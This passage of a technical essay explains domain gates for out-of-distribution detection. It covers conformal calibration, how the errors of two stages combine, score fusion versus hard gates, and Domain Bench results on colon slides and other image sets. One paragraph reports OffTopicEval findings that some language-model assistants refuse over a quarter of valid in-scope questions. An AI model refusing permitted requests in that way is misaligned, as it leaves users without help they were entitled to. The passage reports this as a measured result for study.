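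Under this formula, the smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration images is $1/(n+1)$, so a gate set at 0.01 can never reject anything if there are fewer than 99 images. This problem is easy to miss with an ordinary percentile, because software will still return a 99th percentile from 50 held-out slides. That value usually lies between the two largest distances, and the resulting gate will reject between 2% and 4% of valid slides on average.

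Even with enough images, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 independent calibration slides, the gate has about a one in twenty chance of an actual false rejection rate above 3%. With 999, the rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee is also an average over inputs. If one hospital supplies 5% of the slides, the gate could reject a fifth of that hospital's slides and none of the others while still meeting its 1% target.

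Exchangeability fails when many calibration patches come from a few patients and the new patch comes from another. Taking one patch from each held-out patient avoids this, but a 1% level then requires at least 99 patients. Exchangeability also fails when a laboratory changes its scanner, so the calibration can become outdated. The p-value provides no guarantee about X-rays, because the calibration uses only valid images.

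### Other kinds of gate

An operator can also build a gate from other information.

| Gate | What it needs | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| kNN distance on frozen features | Images from the domain | Odd or near-duplicate training images |
| Classifier trained against outside images | Examples of outside images | Outside sources missing from its training |
| Vision-language model | A description of the domain in words | Fine distinctions, false alarms, changes of wording |
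| Density model | Many images from the domain | Unusual inputs that still get a high density |
| Metadata and file rules | Correct metadata | Mislabelled files |

A classifier trained to separate colon slides from a collection of other images is the most direct of these. It should work well if the operator knows what is likely to arrive by mistake, such as X-rays stored on the same server. But it may learn to recognise only the particular non-colon images it was trained on. In their survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that detectors trained on outliers tend to perform better than others but are sensitive to the choice of outliers.

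### How much of the gain is dataset identity

In *Dataset identity, not novelty* (October 2026), Lee and Kang measured how badly this sensitivity can distort test results. They fitted detectors on the features of trained image classifiers and tested each one under two protocols.

The within protocol fits the detector on half of the valid images and half of one OOD dataset, then tests it on the other halves. The hold-out protocol keeps the same valid images for fitting and the same test images, but replaces the OOD images used for fitting with halves of all the other OOD datasets. The detector is therefore tested on an OOD dataset that was not used to fit it. Lee and Kang call the drop in AUROC from the within protocol to the hold-out protocol the inflation.

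One of the detectors was a ridge classifier, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, fit on the raw features after a standard rescaling. The table compares it with a distance-based score that uses no OOD data. The ImageNet figures are averages over 11 networks, and the CIFAR-100 figures are averages over six.

| Valid images | No OOD data used | Ridge fit, within protocol | Ridge fit, hold-out protocol |
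|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.13% | 98.91% | 91.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.84% | 94.51% | 74.70% |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared when the test used an OOD dataset that was not used in the ridge fit. On CIFAR-100, the entire gain disappeared, and the ridge fit performed worse than the score that used no OOD data.

The reason is geometric. Let $\Delta$ be the arrow from the average valid image to the average image of the test OOD dataset, with its length measured in standard deviations. A linear detector that has seen this dataset points along $\Delta$ and separates the two groups by the full length, $\|\Delta\|$. A detector fitted on other datasets points along their average arrow. If the angle between the two arrows is $\theta$, it achieves only $\|\Delta\|\cos\theta$, so the loss is

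$$\|\Delta\|(1-\cos\theta).$$

For the full set of features on ImageNet, the average length was 3.55 and the average cosine was about 0.49. These values correspond to AUROCs of roughly 99% and 89%, close to the measured results.

The kind of information the detector receives matters more than its number of parameters. Lee and Kang gave two detectors, each with 13 parameters, the distances from an image to the class averages. One received the distances in a fixed class order, so it could learn that a certain OOD dataset lies near a certain class, and its inflation on ImageNet was 11.45 points. The other received them sorted by size, which hides the classes, and its inflation was 2.27 points.

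Lee and Kang tested add-on detectors for ordinary image classifiers, not domain gates, so applying their result to gates is an inference. The loss might be smaller for a gate, because X-rays, street scenes and handwritten digits may all differ from colon slides in some shared way. But a gate trained against outside images could also learn to recognize the particular datasets it was shown. An operator can check for this by training on all but one outside source and testing on the one left out. Collecting outside images from more sources should help, since the inflation fell steadily as Lee and Kang added datasets to the fit.

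Choosing a single setting appears to be safe. When Lee and Kang tuned one constant on the dataset that the benchmark sets aside for validation, the inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. For the kNN gate, Yang and colleagues chose settings such as k (from 50, 100 and 200) using photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a general collection that also appears in their tests. Choosing among so few values probably did little to inflate the gate's results.

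### Finding outside images in the deployment stream

A deployed system receives real but unlabelled examples of foreign inputs. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) tries to pick them out and then train a detector on them. It relies on gradients, which describe how each weight in a network would have to change to fit an image better.

1. Train a classifier on labelled valid images and average its gradients over them.
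2. Compute a gradient for each unlabelled image, treating the classifier's own prediction as the label, and take the median of each coordinate over all these images.
3. Remove the images whose removal brings this median closest to the average from step 1, and repeat until further removals make little difference.
4. Treat the removed images as outliers and train a detector to separate them from the labelled ones.

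The final step follows *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024), which picks outliers by how far their gradients extend along the direction in which the gradients vary most.

With CIFAR-100 as the valid data, the Medix detector accepted 5.42% of OOD images at a threshold that passed 95% of valid ones. The best competing method that used no unlabelled data accepted 42.81%. However, in the main tests, half of the unlabelled images came from the same OOD dataset as the test images. This resembles Lee and Kang's "within" protocol, so the 5.42% measures how well Medix handles OOD sources that have already appeared in the stream. Abbas and colleagues also report that Medix outperformed other methods in a separate test on unseen OOD data.

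Foreign images are probably much rarer in a hospital's stream. Abbas and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of outliers that an ideal version of their filter misses, and one term of it is $(1-\pi)/2\pi$, where $\pi$ is the share of outliers in the stream. Once $\pi$ falls to a third, this term alone reaches 100%, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the filter catches any outliers, although it may still work.

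### Asking a vision-language model

A model that handles both images and text allows the operator to define the domain in words. The simplest version uses CLIP, which places images and captions in one feature space. The operator writes a caption for the domain and captions for some alternatives, and the gate compares each with the image. If $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between the image and caption $j$, the probability assigned to caption $k$ is

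$$p_k = \frac{e^{c_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant, often 0.01.

This gate can fail on inputs that none of the captions describe. Suppose the only captions are "a microscope slide of tissue" and "a chest X-ray", and a satellite photograph has similarities of 0.15 and 0.12 to them. The photograph matches neither caption well, but the formula gives the first a probability of 95%.

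A conversational model can act as a more flexible gate by judging whether an image is of the right kind. In *MedObvious*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on a related task. Each model saw a grid of four or nine medical images and had to find the one that didn't belong, or answer that all of them did. The best model averaged 63.2%, against 88.4% for a human expert. False alarms were common on grids with nothing wrong, where GPT-5-nano was right 14.8% of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B 2.9% and the expert 95.7%.

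A gate with that many false alarms would be useless, but the test was harder than a gate's job in one respect, because the models had to compare several images and a gate checks only one. The test also included none of the leading models of late 2026. Results on single images are more encouraging. For *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), a benchmark of Korean medical licensing questions, four models sorted 2,043 images into nine categories such as X-ray, CT and ultrasound. All four gave the same label for 89.2% of the images, and a clinician reviewed every label. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, but a gate could send an image to a person when models disagree.

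The width of the domain also affects how hard the gate is to build. In *DrVD-Bench* (2025), the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B recognised the type of scan for 98% of ultrasound images but the body part for only 65%. A gate that admits all ultrasound is therefore easier to build than one that admits only liver ultrasound.

Small changes in the question can greatly affect a model's performance. In Khan and colleagues' test, MedGemma 1.5 scored 86.1% when it stated the position of the odd image freely and 23.6% when it chose from a list of options. An operator should therefore settle the wording first and then measure false rejections on valid images. If the model provides a probability for "yes", the operator can use it as a score and calibrate it with conformal p-values, as with kNN distance.

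### Density models and file rules

A density model learns how probable each image is within the domain, and the gate rejects images with low density. However, an image can have high density without being typical. For example, in a bell-shaped distribution over 384 independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of one, density is highest at the centre, but almost every sample lies about 19.6 units away from it. An input at the centre, perhaps a featureless grey image, would get a higher density than any real slide. A density gate therefore needs testing on bland images as well as strange ones.

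Rules about files need far fewer resources. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has a field for the type of scan, and a rule can require "slide microscopy" there. Other rules can check the image size or require colour, which would stop most X-rays. Simple pixel statistics catch broken inputs. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a vision-language model was given a blank image and answered that the patient was lying down. The standard deviation of the pixel values was zero, which was enough to flag the image.

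Metadata rules make a good first check, but they fail on mislabelled files, which are one possible source of stray X-rays. The gate behind them should therefore examine the image itself.

### Gates for text

Text systems face the same two problems. A bank's assistant may receive a question about chemistry, which is out-of-domain, or a banking request that nobody planned for, which is an unknown intent. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to admit a request before classifying its intent. The system compares each admitted request with stored examples of intents and passes the closest examples to a language model, which chooses the intent. A detector for unknown intents would belong in this second stage.

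The kNN gate also works for text, almost unchanged. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) applied kNN and Mahalanobis distance to features from RoBERTa, a general language model, without further training. They set each threshold to accept 95% of valid texts. With newsgroup posts as the valid data, the frozen model accepted none of the texts from a logical reasoning dataset, while the best fine-tuned version accepted 24.8%. But with kNN distance, the frozen model accepted 84.5% of news stories from unknown classes, while a fine-tuned one accepted 46.5%. As with images, frozen features were better for checking the domain and fine-tuned features were better for detecting unknown classes.

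The frozen gate can also be too strict. When the valid data were long film reviews, a gate using Mahalanobis distance on the frozen features rejected 99.6% of short film reviews from another dataset, although both datasets have the same two classes, positive and negative.

Many developers now skip the separate gate and tell a language model which subjects to accept. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with 20 open-weight models and 21 assistants, each with a written description of its job. On average, the models failed to refuse 12.24% of plainly off-topic questions, but results varied widely between models. In English, the largest Qwen-3 model accepted 99.05% of valid questions and refused 99.32% of off-topic ones. Llama-3.3 70B also accepted nearly all valid questions but refused only 69.73% of off-topic ones. Mistral 24B refused 99.91% of off-topic questions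 but also refused more than a quarter of valid ones. Rewriting the off-topic questions to resemble valid ones raised the average failure rate to 70.72%.

A developer can instead give the decision to a separate model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) includes prompts for GPT-4o to compare a question with a knowledge base and label the question in-domain or out-of-domain. Under one prompt, a question is out-of-domain if it differs in "topic, goal, or phrasing". The gate could then reject a customer's question about the right subject because of its unusual wording.

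*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes a text gate fitted only on in-domain requests and warns that false rejections may fall unevenly across topics and user groups. It recommends calibrating the threshold on representative traffic and monitoring errors over time. A conformal guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, so an operator who wants to protect a particular group has to measure that group's false rejections separately or calibrate a threshold for it.

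## How the errors of the two stages combine

A two-stage detector accepts an input only if both stages accept it. Adding a domain check before an existing detector can therefore only increase false rejections and reduce misses. The size of each change depends on each stage's error rate and on how often both stages are wrong about the same input.

### The two formulas

Let $a_1$ be the share of valid inputs that the gate rejects. The rest reach the second stage, which rejects a share $a_2$ of them. The total false-rejection rate is

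$$A = a_1 + (1-a_1)\,a_2 = a_1 + a_2 - a_1a_2.$$

If the gate rejects 1% and the second stage rejects 5%, $A$ is 5.95%. $A$ always lies between the larger rate and the sum of the two rates, because the formula subtracts their product from the sum, and the product is never more than the smaller rate.

Misses multiply. If the gate accepts a share $b_1$ of some group of OOD inputs, and the second stage accepts a share $b_2$ of those that reach it, the detector misses

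$$B = b_1b_2.$$

Out-of-domain and unknown-class inputs need separate calculations. If the gate misses 2% of out-of-domain inputs and the second stage misses 40% of those, the two stages together miss 0.8%. For unknown classes, the gate is supposed to pass nearly everything, so its miss rate $b_1$ is close to one and the combined miss rate $B$ is close to the second stage's own miss rate.

Medical testers use the same rule when they treat a patient as infected if either of two tests is positive. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2024) derives the rule's error rates for tests that err independently. It also notes that giving the second test only to patients who test negative on the first produces the same error rates as giving everybody both, with fewer tests. A two-stage detector saves little this way, because most of its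 inputs are valid and go through both stages.

### A worked example with 100,000 inputs

Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive, of which 99,000 are valid, 500 are out-of-domain and 500 are unknown-class. The gate rejects 1% of the valid inputs, misses 2% of the out-of-domain ones and passes 98% of the unknown-class ones. The second stage rejects 5% of valid inputs and misses 40% of out-of-domain inputs and 60% of unknown-class inputs. Assume the two stages make errors independently.

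| | Valid | Out-of-domain | Unknown-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive | 99,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Stop at the gate | 990 | 490 | 10 |
| Stop at the second stage | 4,900 | 6 | 196 |
| Get a label | 93,110 | 4 | 294 |

The detector falsely rejects about 5,890 in-distribution inputs and misses 298 OOD inputs, nearly all of them from unknown classes. It raises about 6,590 alarms, 702 (11%) of which are correct.

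That share is low mainly because OOD inputs are rare. If they made up 10% of the inputs instead of 1%, 57% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The gate's alarms are also correct far more often than the second stage's. The gate raises 1,490 alarms, of which 34% are correct. The second stage raises about 5,100, of which 4% are correct, so a pathologist who reviews them would see about 24 valid slides for every OOD image.

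Without the gate, the second stage would make 4,950 false rejections and miss 200 out-of-domain and 300 unknown-class inputs. The gate catches 202 more out-of-distribution inputs but adds 940 false rejections. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong label does compared with an unnecessary review.

An operator can learn more from the gate's alarms by also running the second stage on the images it flags, which takes only 1,490 extra runs. In the example, both stages would flag about 348 images, and 86% of those alarms would be right. *Derivation of Generalized Equations for the Predictive Value of Sequential Screening Tests* (2020) uses Bayes' theorem to show the same effect in medical testing, where each further positive result from an independent test makes the diagnosis more certain. The 86% depends heavily on independence, since it assumes that both stages flag only about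 50 valid images.

### When both stages err on the same inputs

The two formulas hold whether or not the stages are independent, provided that $a_2$ and $b_2$ are measured only on inputs that passed the gate. Using second-stage rates measured on all inputs can give wrong results.

If the operator knows only each stage's error rates on all inputs, the combined error rates depend on how many inputs both stages get wrong. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), which applies its methods to mammography, counts the false positives of two combined diagnostics by adding the false positives of each and subtracting those counted twice. The same subtraction gives the possible range of each error rate in the example.

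| | Least overlap in this error | Independent stages | Most overlap in this error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rejections | 5,940 | 5,890 | 4,950 |
| Out-of-domain misses | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Unknown-class misses | 290 | 294 | 300 |

When the two stages make errors on the same images, the detector falsely rejects fewer valid images but misses more out-of-domain ones. If the valid slides that the gate rejects are the same blurred ones that the second stage would reject anyway, the gate adds no false rejections. If the ten out-of-domain images that pass the gate also pass the second stage, the detector misses ten instead of four. Deliberate attacks can cause this overlap. The detector can't miss more out-of-domain images than the ten that pass the gate, so a good gate limits these misses however the errors are correlated.

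Using different features in the two stages should reduce the overlap between their errors, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because an image with a large smudge may look unusual in any feature space. The operator can measure the effect on valid inputs by running both stages on the same held-out valid images and counting those on which at least one score exceeds its threshold. *Test for Incremental Value of New Biomarkers Based on OR Rules* (2018) similarly uses the joint distribution of two markers to calculate the error rates of a rule that gives a positive result when either marker is positive.

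### Dividing a false-rejection budget

An operator often starts from a limit on false rejections, such as the number of slides that pathologists can review. For a total budget $A$, a gate that uses $a_1$ leaves the second stage

$$a_2 = \frac{A-a_1}{1-a_1}.$$

The best split depends on how fast misses fall as each stage becomes stricter. Suppose that each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one on valid inputs, and the same curve shifted upwards on OOD inputs. The gate's rates in the example then correspond to shifts of 4.38 for out-of-domain inputs and 0.27 for unknown-class inputs. The second stage's rates correspond to shifts of 1.90 and 1.39. The table is for independent stages and a fixed budget of 5.95%.

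| Gate's false rejections | Second stage's, among inputs that pass | Out-of-domain misses | Unknown-class misses | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no gate) | 5.95% | 184 | 283 | 467 |
| 0.1% | 5.86% | 18 | 284 | 302 |
| 0.5% | 5.48% | 7 | 288 | 295 |
| 1% | 5.00% | 4 | 294 | 298 |
| 3% | 3.04% | 2 | 324 | 326 |

Giving the gate the first tenth of a percentage point of the budget catches many out-of-domain inputs, because they lie so far from valid ones. Beyond about 0.5%, the gate has few out-of-domain inputs left to catch, so the rest of the budget is more useful in the second stage. An even split (last row) misses 31 more inputs than the best split.

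False rejections are best split between the two stages when moving one from either stage to the other would not reduce the overall harm from misses. If missing an out-of-domain input is worse than missing an unknown class, the best split gives the gate a larger share. A very low false rejection rate at the gate also requires more calibration images. With conformal p-values, a rate of 0.5% requires at least 199 images, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

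When the operator doesn't know how the errors overlap, the safe choice is to make the two standalone rates add up to the budget. This is the Bonferroni method, which usually splits the budget evenly but also works with uneven shares. It leaves little of the budget unused here. If the stages are independent, rates of 1% and 4.95% give a total of 5.90%, compared with a budget of 5.95%.

However, conformal calibration keeps each rate at its target only on average over calibration sets. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method with a stronger guarantee. If the operator's calibration set is large enough, the false-rejection rate for that particular set stays within a chosen limit with a chosen high probability, whatever the dependence between the scores. The method computes a conformal p-value for each score and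 uses stricter cut-offs, which depend on how many of the p-values are low. With two scores, a 6% limit and the cautious setting the paper uses to illustrate calibration sizes, it rejects an input if either p-value is at most 1% or both are at most 2%.

### Should the detector average the scores instead?

These examples use a hard gate, meaning that the second stage cannot overturn a rejection by the first. The alternative is score fusion, which combines the two stages' scores into one number and compares it with one threshold.

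Yang and colleagues argue against averaging the two scores. In an average, the DINOv2 score would dilute the supervised score's evidence on unknown classes, and the supervised score would dilute the DINOv2 score's evidence on out-of-domain inputs. A hard gate uses the stronger model for each decision. They did not test an averaged score, so the argument has no direct experimental support.

The bell-curve model gives a way to check it. Each rule below makes false rejections on 5.95% of valid inputs.

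| Rule | Out-of-domain misses | Unknown-class misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 184 | 283 |
| Average of the two scores | 1 | 324 |
| Hard gate at 1% | 4 | 294 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 280 |

Averaging the two stages' scores impairs the detection of unknown classes, as Yang and colleagues predict, because the gate's score adds mostly noise to that task. But averaging detects out-of-domain inputs slightly better than the hard gate does, because the second-stage score also contains some information about them. Without that information, averaging would miss 31 out-of-domain inputs and the hard gate about 10.

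Magesh and colleagues give a cleaner example of both effects. Two independent scores each follow a standard normal distribution on valid inputs. If one group of OOD inputs raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the changes cancel in the sum, so a test on the sum rejects these inputs no more often than valid ones. If a second group raises both scores by 1, testing the sum works better than testing each score separately. A test on the sum that rejects 5% of valid inputs detects 5% of the first group and 41% of the second. Two separate tests that each reject 2.5% of valid inputs together detect about 17% and 31%.

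The two stages' scores can shift in opposite directions. On colon slides, Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2's features ranked unknown tissue as more familiar than tissue from the training classes, so adding it to a useful second-stage score would cancel part of that score's signal.

### The likelihood-ratio reply

The best possible rule is neither a hard gate nor a plain average. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, state the problem as minimising misses within a false-rejection budget. The optimal rule rejects an input when it is sufficiently more probable among OOD inputs than among valid ones. Applied to a pair of scores $s=(s_1,s_2)$, with equal numbers of out-of-domain and unknown-class inputs, the rule is to reject when

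$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p_{\text{domain}}(s)}{p_{\text{valid}}(s)} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p_{\text{class}}(s)}{p_{\text{valid}}(s)} > t,$$

where $p_{\text{domain}}$, $p_{\text{class}}$ and $p_{\text{valid}}$ are the densities of the score pair among out-of-domain, unknown-class and valid inputs.

The optimal rule also takes an average, but of likelihood ratios instead of scores, so one very large ratio can keep the average above the threshold. For example, an image with a gate score of 4 and a second-stage score of −2 has a mean score of 1. This is just under the averaging rule's threshold of 1.1, so that rule accepts the image. Its likelihood ratios are about 10 for out-of-domain and 0.07 for unknown-class. Their average is about 5, well above the optimal rule's threshold of about 1.7, so the optimal rule rejects the image, as the hard gate does. Yang and colleagues' objection therefore applies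 to averaging raw scores, not to fusion in general.

The hard gate makes mistakes on borderline images. It accepts any image whose two scores are both below their thresholds, 2.33 and 1.64 in the example, so the region it accepts is a rectangle. An image that scores 2.2 and 1.6 lies just inside the corner and gets a label. The optimal rule rejects that image because valid images rarely come so close to both limits at once. In this model, the hard gate misses only 14 more out of 1,000 OOD inputs than the optimal rule does.

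The likelihood ratio is hard to use because it requires the densities of OOD scores, which operators rarely know. Narasimhan and colleagues use estimates instead. They also want the system to reject valid inputs that the classifier would label wrongly. The optimal rule for this combined task adds a term for the classifier's uncertainty to the density ratio. They compared this sum with SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies two transformed scores and in general cannot match the optimal rule. With ImageNet as the valid data, one version of the sum had the lowest combined loss from errors on five of eight OOD datasets but did worse than SIRC on the other three. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute the weak results to scores that detect those datasets poorly.

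### Evidence from combined detectors

Tests of score fusion suggest that averaging works when the combined classifiers are about equally good. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues averaged the class probabilities of a supervised classifier, a classifier trained on CLIP's features and zero-shot CLIP. With ImageNet as the valid data, the individual classifiers had AUROCs of 75% to 78% on a difficult OOD dataset, and the averaged probabilities reached 82%. On held-out classes of satellite images, zero-shot CLIP reached only 72.5%, while the best classifier reached 96.3%. Averaging gave 94.3% because the weak classifier lowered the result, much as Yang and colleagues warn.

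Converting scores to p-values before combining them can better preserve strong evidence. Fisher's method multiplies the p-values and calculates how unusual the product is. If one score has a p-value of 0.0001 and the other 0.5, Fisher's combined p-value is about 0.0005, while averaging the corresponding z-scores gives about 0.004. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) found that p-value methods performed better overall than the mean, minimum or maximum of rescaled scores. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a version of Fisher's method ranked among the top four detectors in every case.

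Some fusion rules would be a poor replacement for a gate. Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, studied 28 scores and reported that combining them improved detection significantly. One of their four methods finds the share of valid images that score no higher than the new image on every score, and rejects the image if that share is large. This method would accept an X-ray with an extreme gate score but a middling second-stage score, because its share would be only about 50%. Another method is a majority vote that treats ties as OOD. With two detectors, this is the same as the two-stage rule, because one vote is enough to reject.

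With more detectors, a majority vote can accept an input that one of them correctly flagged. Magesh and colleagues combined 11 scores from a network trained on CIFAR-10 and allowed 10% false rejections. Their method caught 97% to 98% of the images in each of four OOD datasets, while a majority vote caught 81% to 91%.

Lee and Kang later questioned the gains reported for combined scores, citing both Novello and Magesh. They found that the gains were also inflated for a linear combination of only 13 quantities computed from a classifier's features. On OOD datasets that were not used to fit it, this combination lost all of its advantage over an unfitted score on CIFAR-100 and about two thirds of it on ImageNet.

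This criticism applies to combinations whose weights come from OOD examples. Magesh and colleagues calibrate their method using only valid images, and a hard gate can be calibrated the same way. If an operator has no representative sample of OOD inputs, a fitted combination's need for them is a stronger reason to prefer a hard gate than the claim that averaging must fail.

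## What adding a gate changed in tests on eleven image datasets

In the worked examples above, a gate removes nearly all out-of-domain misses and does little harm elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested real networks on a benchmark they call Domain Bench and found the same pattern on average. The results for individual datasets are less consistent, and some don't fit the published algorithm.

### How Domain Bench works

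Domain Bench has eleven datasets, each limited to one kind of picture: butterflies, playing cards, colon slides, satellite photographs, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks, kidney tissue and yoga poses. They range from just over 2,000 images (Rock) to over 200,000 (Tissue).

The tests use the adjacent OOD method, which Yang and colleagues introduced in their paper on label blindness. A random third of each dataset's classes is held out as unknown, and each of five random seeds gives a different selection.

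Each detector then received three groups of images. The valid inputs were test images from the trained classes, and the unknown-class inputs were images from the held-out classes. The out-of-domain inputs came from eight other collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures, scenes (Places365), three sets of everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet), and chest X-rays. All but the X-rays are standard test sets in the OpenOOD benchmark of Zhang and colleagues.

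Yang and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on every dataset.

- A ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet, received 300 further passes through the data with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss.
- A small DINOv2 received 75 passes with the same loss.
- A second ResNet-50 received 500 passes of supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of same-class images together and pushes different classes apart. It has no logits, so ReAct and energy don't apply to it.

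The gate was the frozen DINOv2 gate described earlier, with its threshold at the 99th percentile of training distances unless stated otherwise.

### The average results

The table gives FPR@95 for the ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy, averaged over ten datasets. Yang and colleagues excluded the eleventh, Rock, from their averages because they considered it an outlier.

| Score | Unknown-class, no gate | Unknown-class, with gate | Out-of-domain, no gate | Out-of-domain, with gate |
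|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN distance | 64.4% | 64.3% | 25.8% | 2.5% |
| ReAct | 71.9% | 72.3% | 47.7% | 4.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.9% | 60.0% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| kNN distance on frozen DINOv2 features, alone | 79.7% | – | 0.9% | – |

A kNN detector without a gate had to reject about one in four valid images to catch 95% of out-of-domain ones. Adding the gate reduced this to one in forty. The gate barely improved detection of unknown classes, as expected, because it is designed to let those images through.

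The other classifiers showed the same pattern. With the fine-tuned DINOv2, the gate reduced the out-of-domain figure from 25.4% to 3.2% for kNN and from 36.4% to 3.7% for ReAct. With the contrastive ResNet, it reduced the figure for kNN from 32.9% to 3.2%.

The improvement was also consistent across seeds. Yang and colleagues compared kNN's out-of-domain results with and without the gate, and the gated detector did better on all five seeds for each dataset. If the gate made no difference, this would happen by luck once in 32 attempts on a given dataset. That gives a p-value of about 0.03, the lowest their test can produce with five pairs. Luck is a very poor explanation for the same result on all eleven datasets.

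These averages leave out one dataset, Rock. Including it raises the gated kNN average from 2.5% to about 7.0%, against 29.1% without a gate. The improvement is still large, but the remaining error is nearly three times as big. Yoga, which the average does include, had a gated error of 11.4% and accounts for almost half of the 2.5%.

The gated detector does worse on out-of-domain images than the gate's own features do alone (2.5% against 0.9%). The 0.9% assumes a threshold chosen using the out-of-domain images, whereas the gate fixes its threshold before seeing them. Fixing the threshold in advance accounts for roughly the whole difference, which is small on most datasets.

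The steady FPR@95 on unknown classes also doesn't show how many more valid images the gate would reject in ordinary use. At an FPR@95 of 64%, the second stage already rejects nearly two thirds of valid images, so most of the gate's false rejections fall on images the second stage would have rejected anyway. If the stages err independently, a gate that rejects 1% of valid images adds only about 0.4 points to that rate. If the second stage were set to reject 5% of valid images, the same gate would add 0.95 points.

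### A colon classifier that receives chest X-rays

The benchmark includes the running example of chest X-rays sent to a colon classifier. The table gives FPR@95 for the cross-entropy ResNet on those X-rays and on some of the other test images.

| Detector | Unknown tissue | Chest X-rays | Digits | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 59.1% | 3.3% | 38.2% | 96.1% |
| Energy | 61.0% | 3.1% | 41.1% | 98.5% |
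| Mahalanobis distance | 40.8% | 16.7% | 27.7% | 13.2% |
| kNN distance | 40.0% | 12.4% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| ReAct | 39.0% | 41.0% | 45.7% | 74.2% |
| Gate, then kNN distance | 41.5% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Gate, then ReAct | 40.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Frozen DINOv2 features, kNN distance alone | 67.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For X-rays, the paper's text cites the drop from 41.0% to 0.4% with ReAct, which is the comparison most favorable to the gate. The two simplest scores already gave about 3% on X-rays without a gate, so a hospital worried only about stray X-rays would gain little from adding one.

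The results across all eight collections strengthen the case for the gate. Energy works on X-rays but fails almost completely on textures, where it would have to reject 98.5% of valid slides to catch 95% of the texture images. An operator who tested energy only on X-rays would miss this failure. With kNN or ReAct as the second stage, the gated detectors rejected less than 1% of valid slides at the same 95% catch rate on every collection.

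The X-ray results also suggest that the gate's features work on unfamiliar kinds of images. DINOv2 was trained on a huge variety of images, so it might recognise everyday photographs only because its training data included many similar ones. Yang and colleagues added the X-rays because they regard both medical domains as unfamiliar to DINOv2, and it still separated the two almost perfectly.

### Costs on individual datasets

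On some datasets, adding the gate made unknown classes harder to detect. With the fine-tuned DINOv2 and kNN, FPR@95 on unknown classes rose from 77.6% to 87.5% on Butterfly and from 69.7% to 82.6% on Cards. With the contrastive ResNet and kNN, it rose from 72.0% to 79.5% on Butterfly and from 34.1% to 41.7% on EuroSAT.

These increases are too large for the gate to have caused them in the obvious way. Suppose the second stage alone has an FPR@95 of $f$, and the gate rejects a share $a_1$ of valid inputs. Put the gate in front and leave the second threshold where it was. The detector still catches at least 95% of the unknown-class inputs, because a gate can only add rejections, and it rejects at most $f + a_1$ of the valid ones. So

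$$\text{FPR@95 with gate} \leq f + a_1.$$

A gate designed to reject 1% of valid inputs should therefore add about one point at most. To add 9.9 points on Butterfly, it would have to reject at least 9.9% of valid butterflies, and nothing else in the results suggests that it did. With the same fine-tuned network on the same dataset, adding the gate changed the figure for ReAct from 69.4% to 69.3% and for Mahalanobis distance from 74.8% to 75.2%.

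A more likely explanation, though this is a conjecture, is that the second stage changed between the two runs. Yang and colleagues tuned their detectors partly on Tiny ImageNet, and a gate rejects nearly all of those images before they reach the second stage. Every setting of the second stage then looks about equally good, so the choice between them is close to arbitrary.

Two further results fit this explanation. With the cross-entropy ResNet and ReAct, adding the gate raised the unknown-class figure on EuroSAT from 55.5% to 65.2% but lowered it on Fashion from 82.0% to 71.0%. Such large changes in both directions look more like the result of different settings than an effect of the gate. Results with Mahalanobis distance, which has no setting like kNN's k or ReAct's ceiling to choose, hardly changed on Butterfly or Cards.

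If the conjecture is right, an operator can avoid this drawback by tuning the second stage on classes held out of the training data rather than on images from other domains, which the gate will already have removed.

### Why the gate failed on Rock

On Rock, adding the gate to the cross-entropy ResNet with kNN lowered the out-of-domain figure only from 61.8% to 52.5%. Yet kNN distance on the frozen DINOv2 features that the gate uses scored 6.6% alone. In the group's 2026 follow-up, Yang and colleagues got a similar 7.2% from the same features with Mahalanobis distance. The features can distinguish rocks from other images well enough, so the problem must be the threshold.

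The Rock dataset mixes close-ups of minerals with photographs of rock formations outdoors, and one of its marble pictures shows a kitchen countertop. These odd images lie far from the rest, and they pushed the threshold up to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon slides. For feature vectors of length one, the squared distance between two images is

$$\|u-v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

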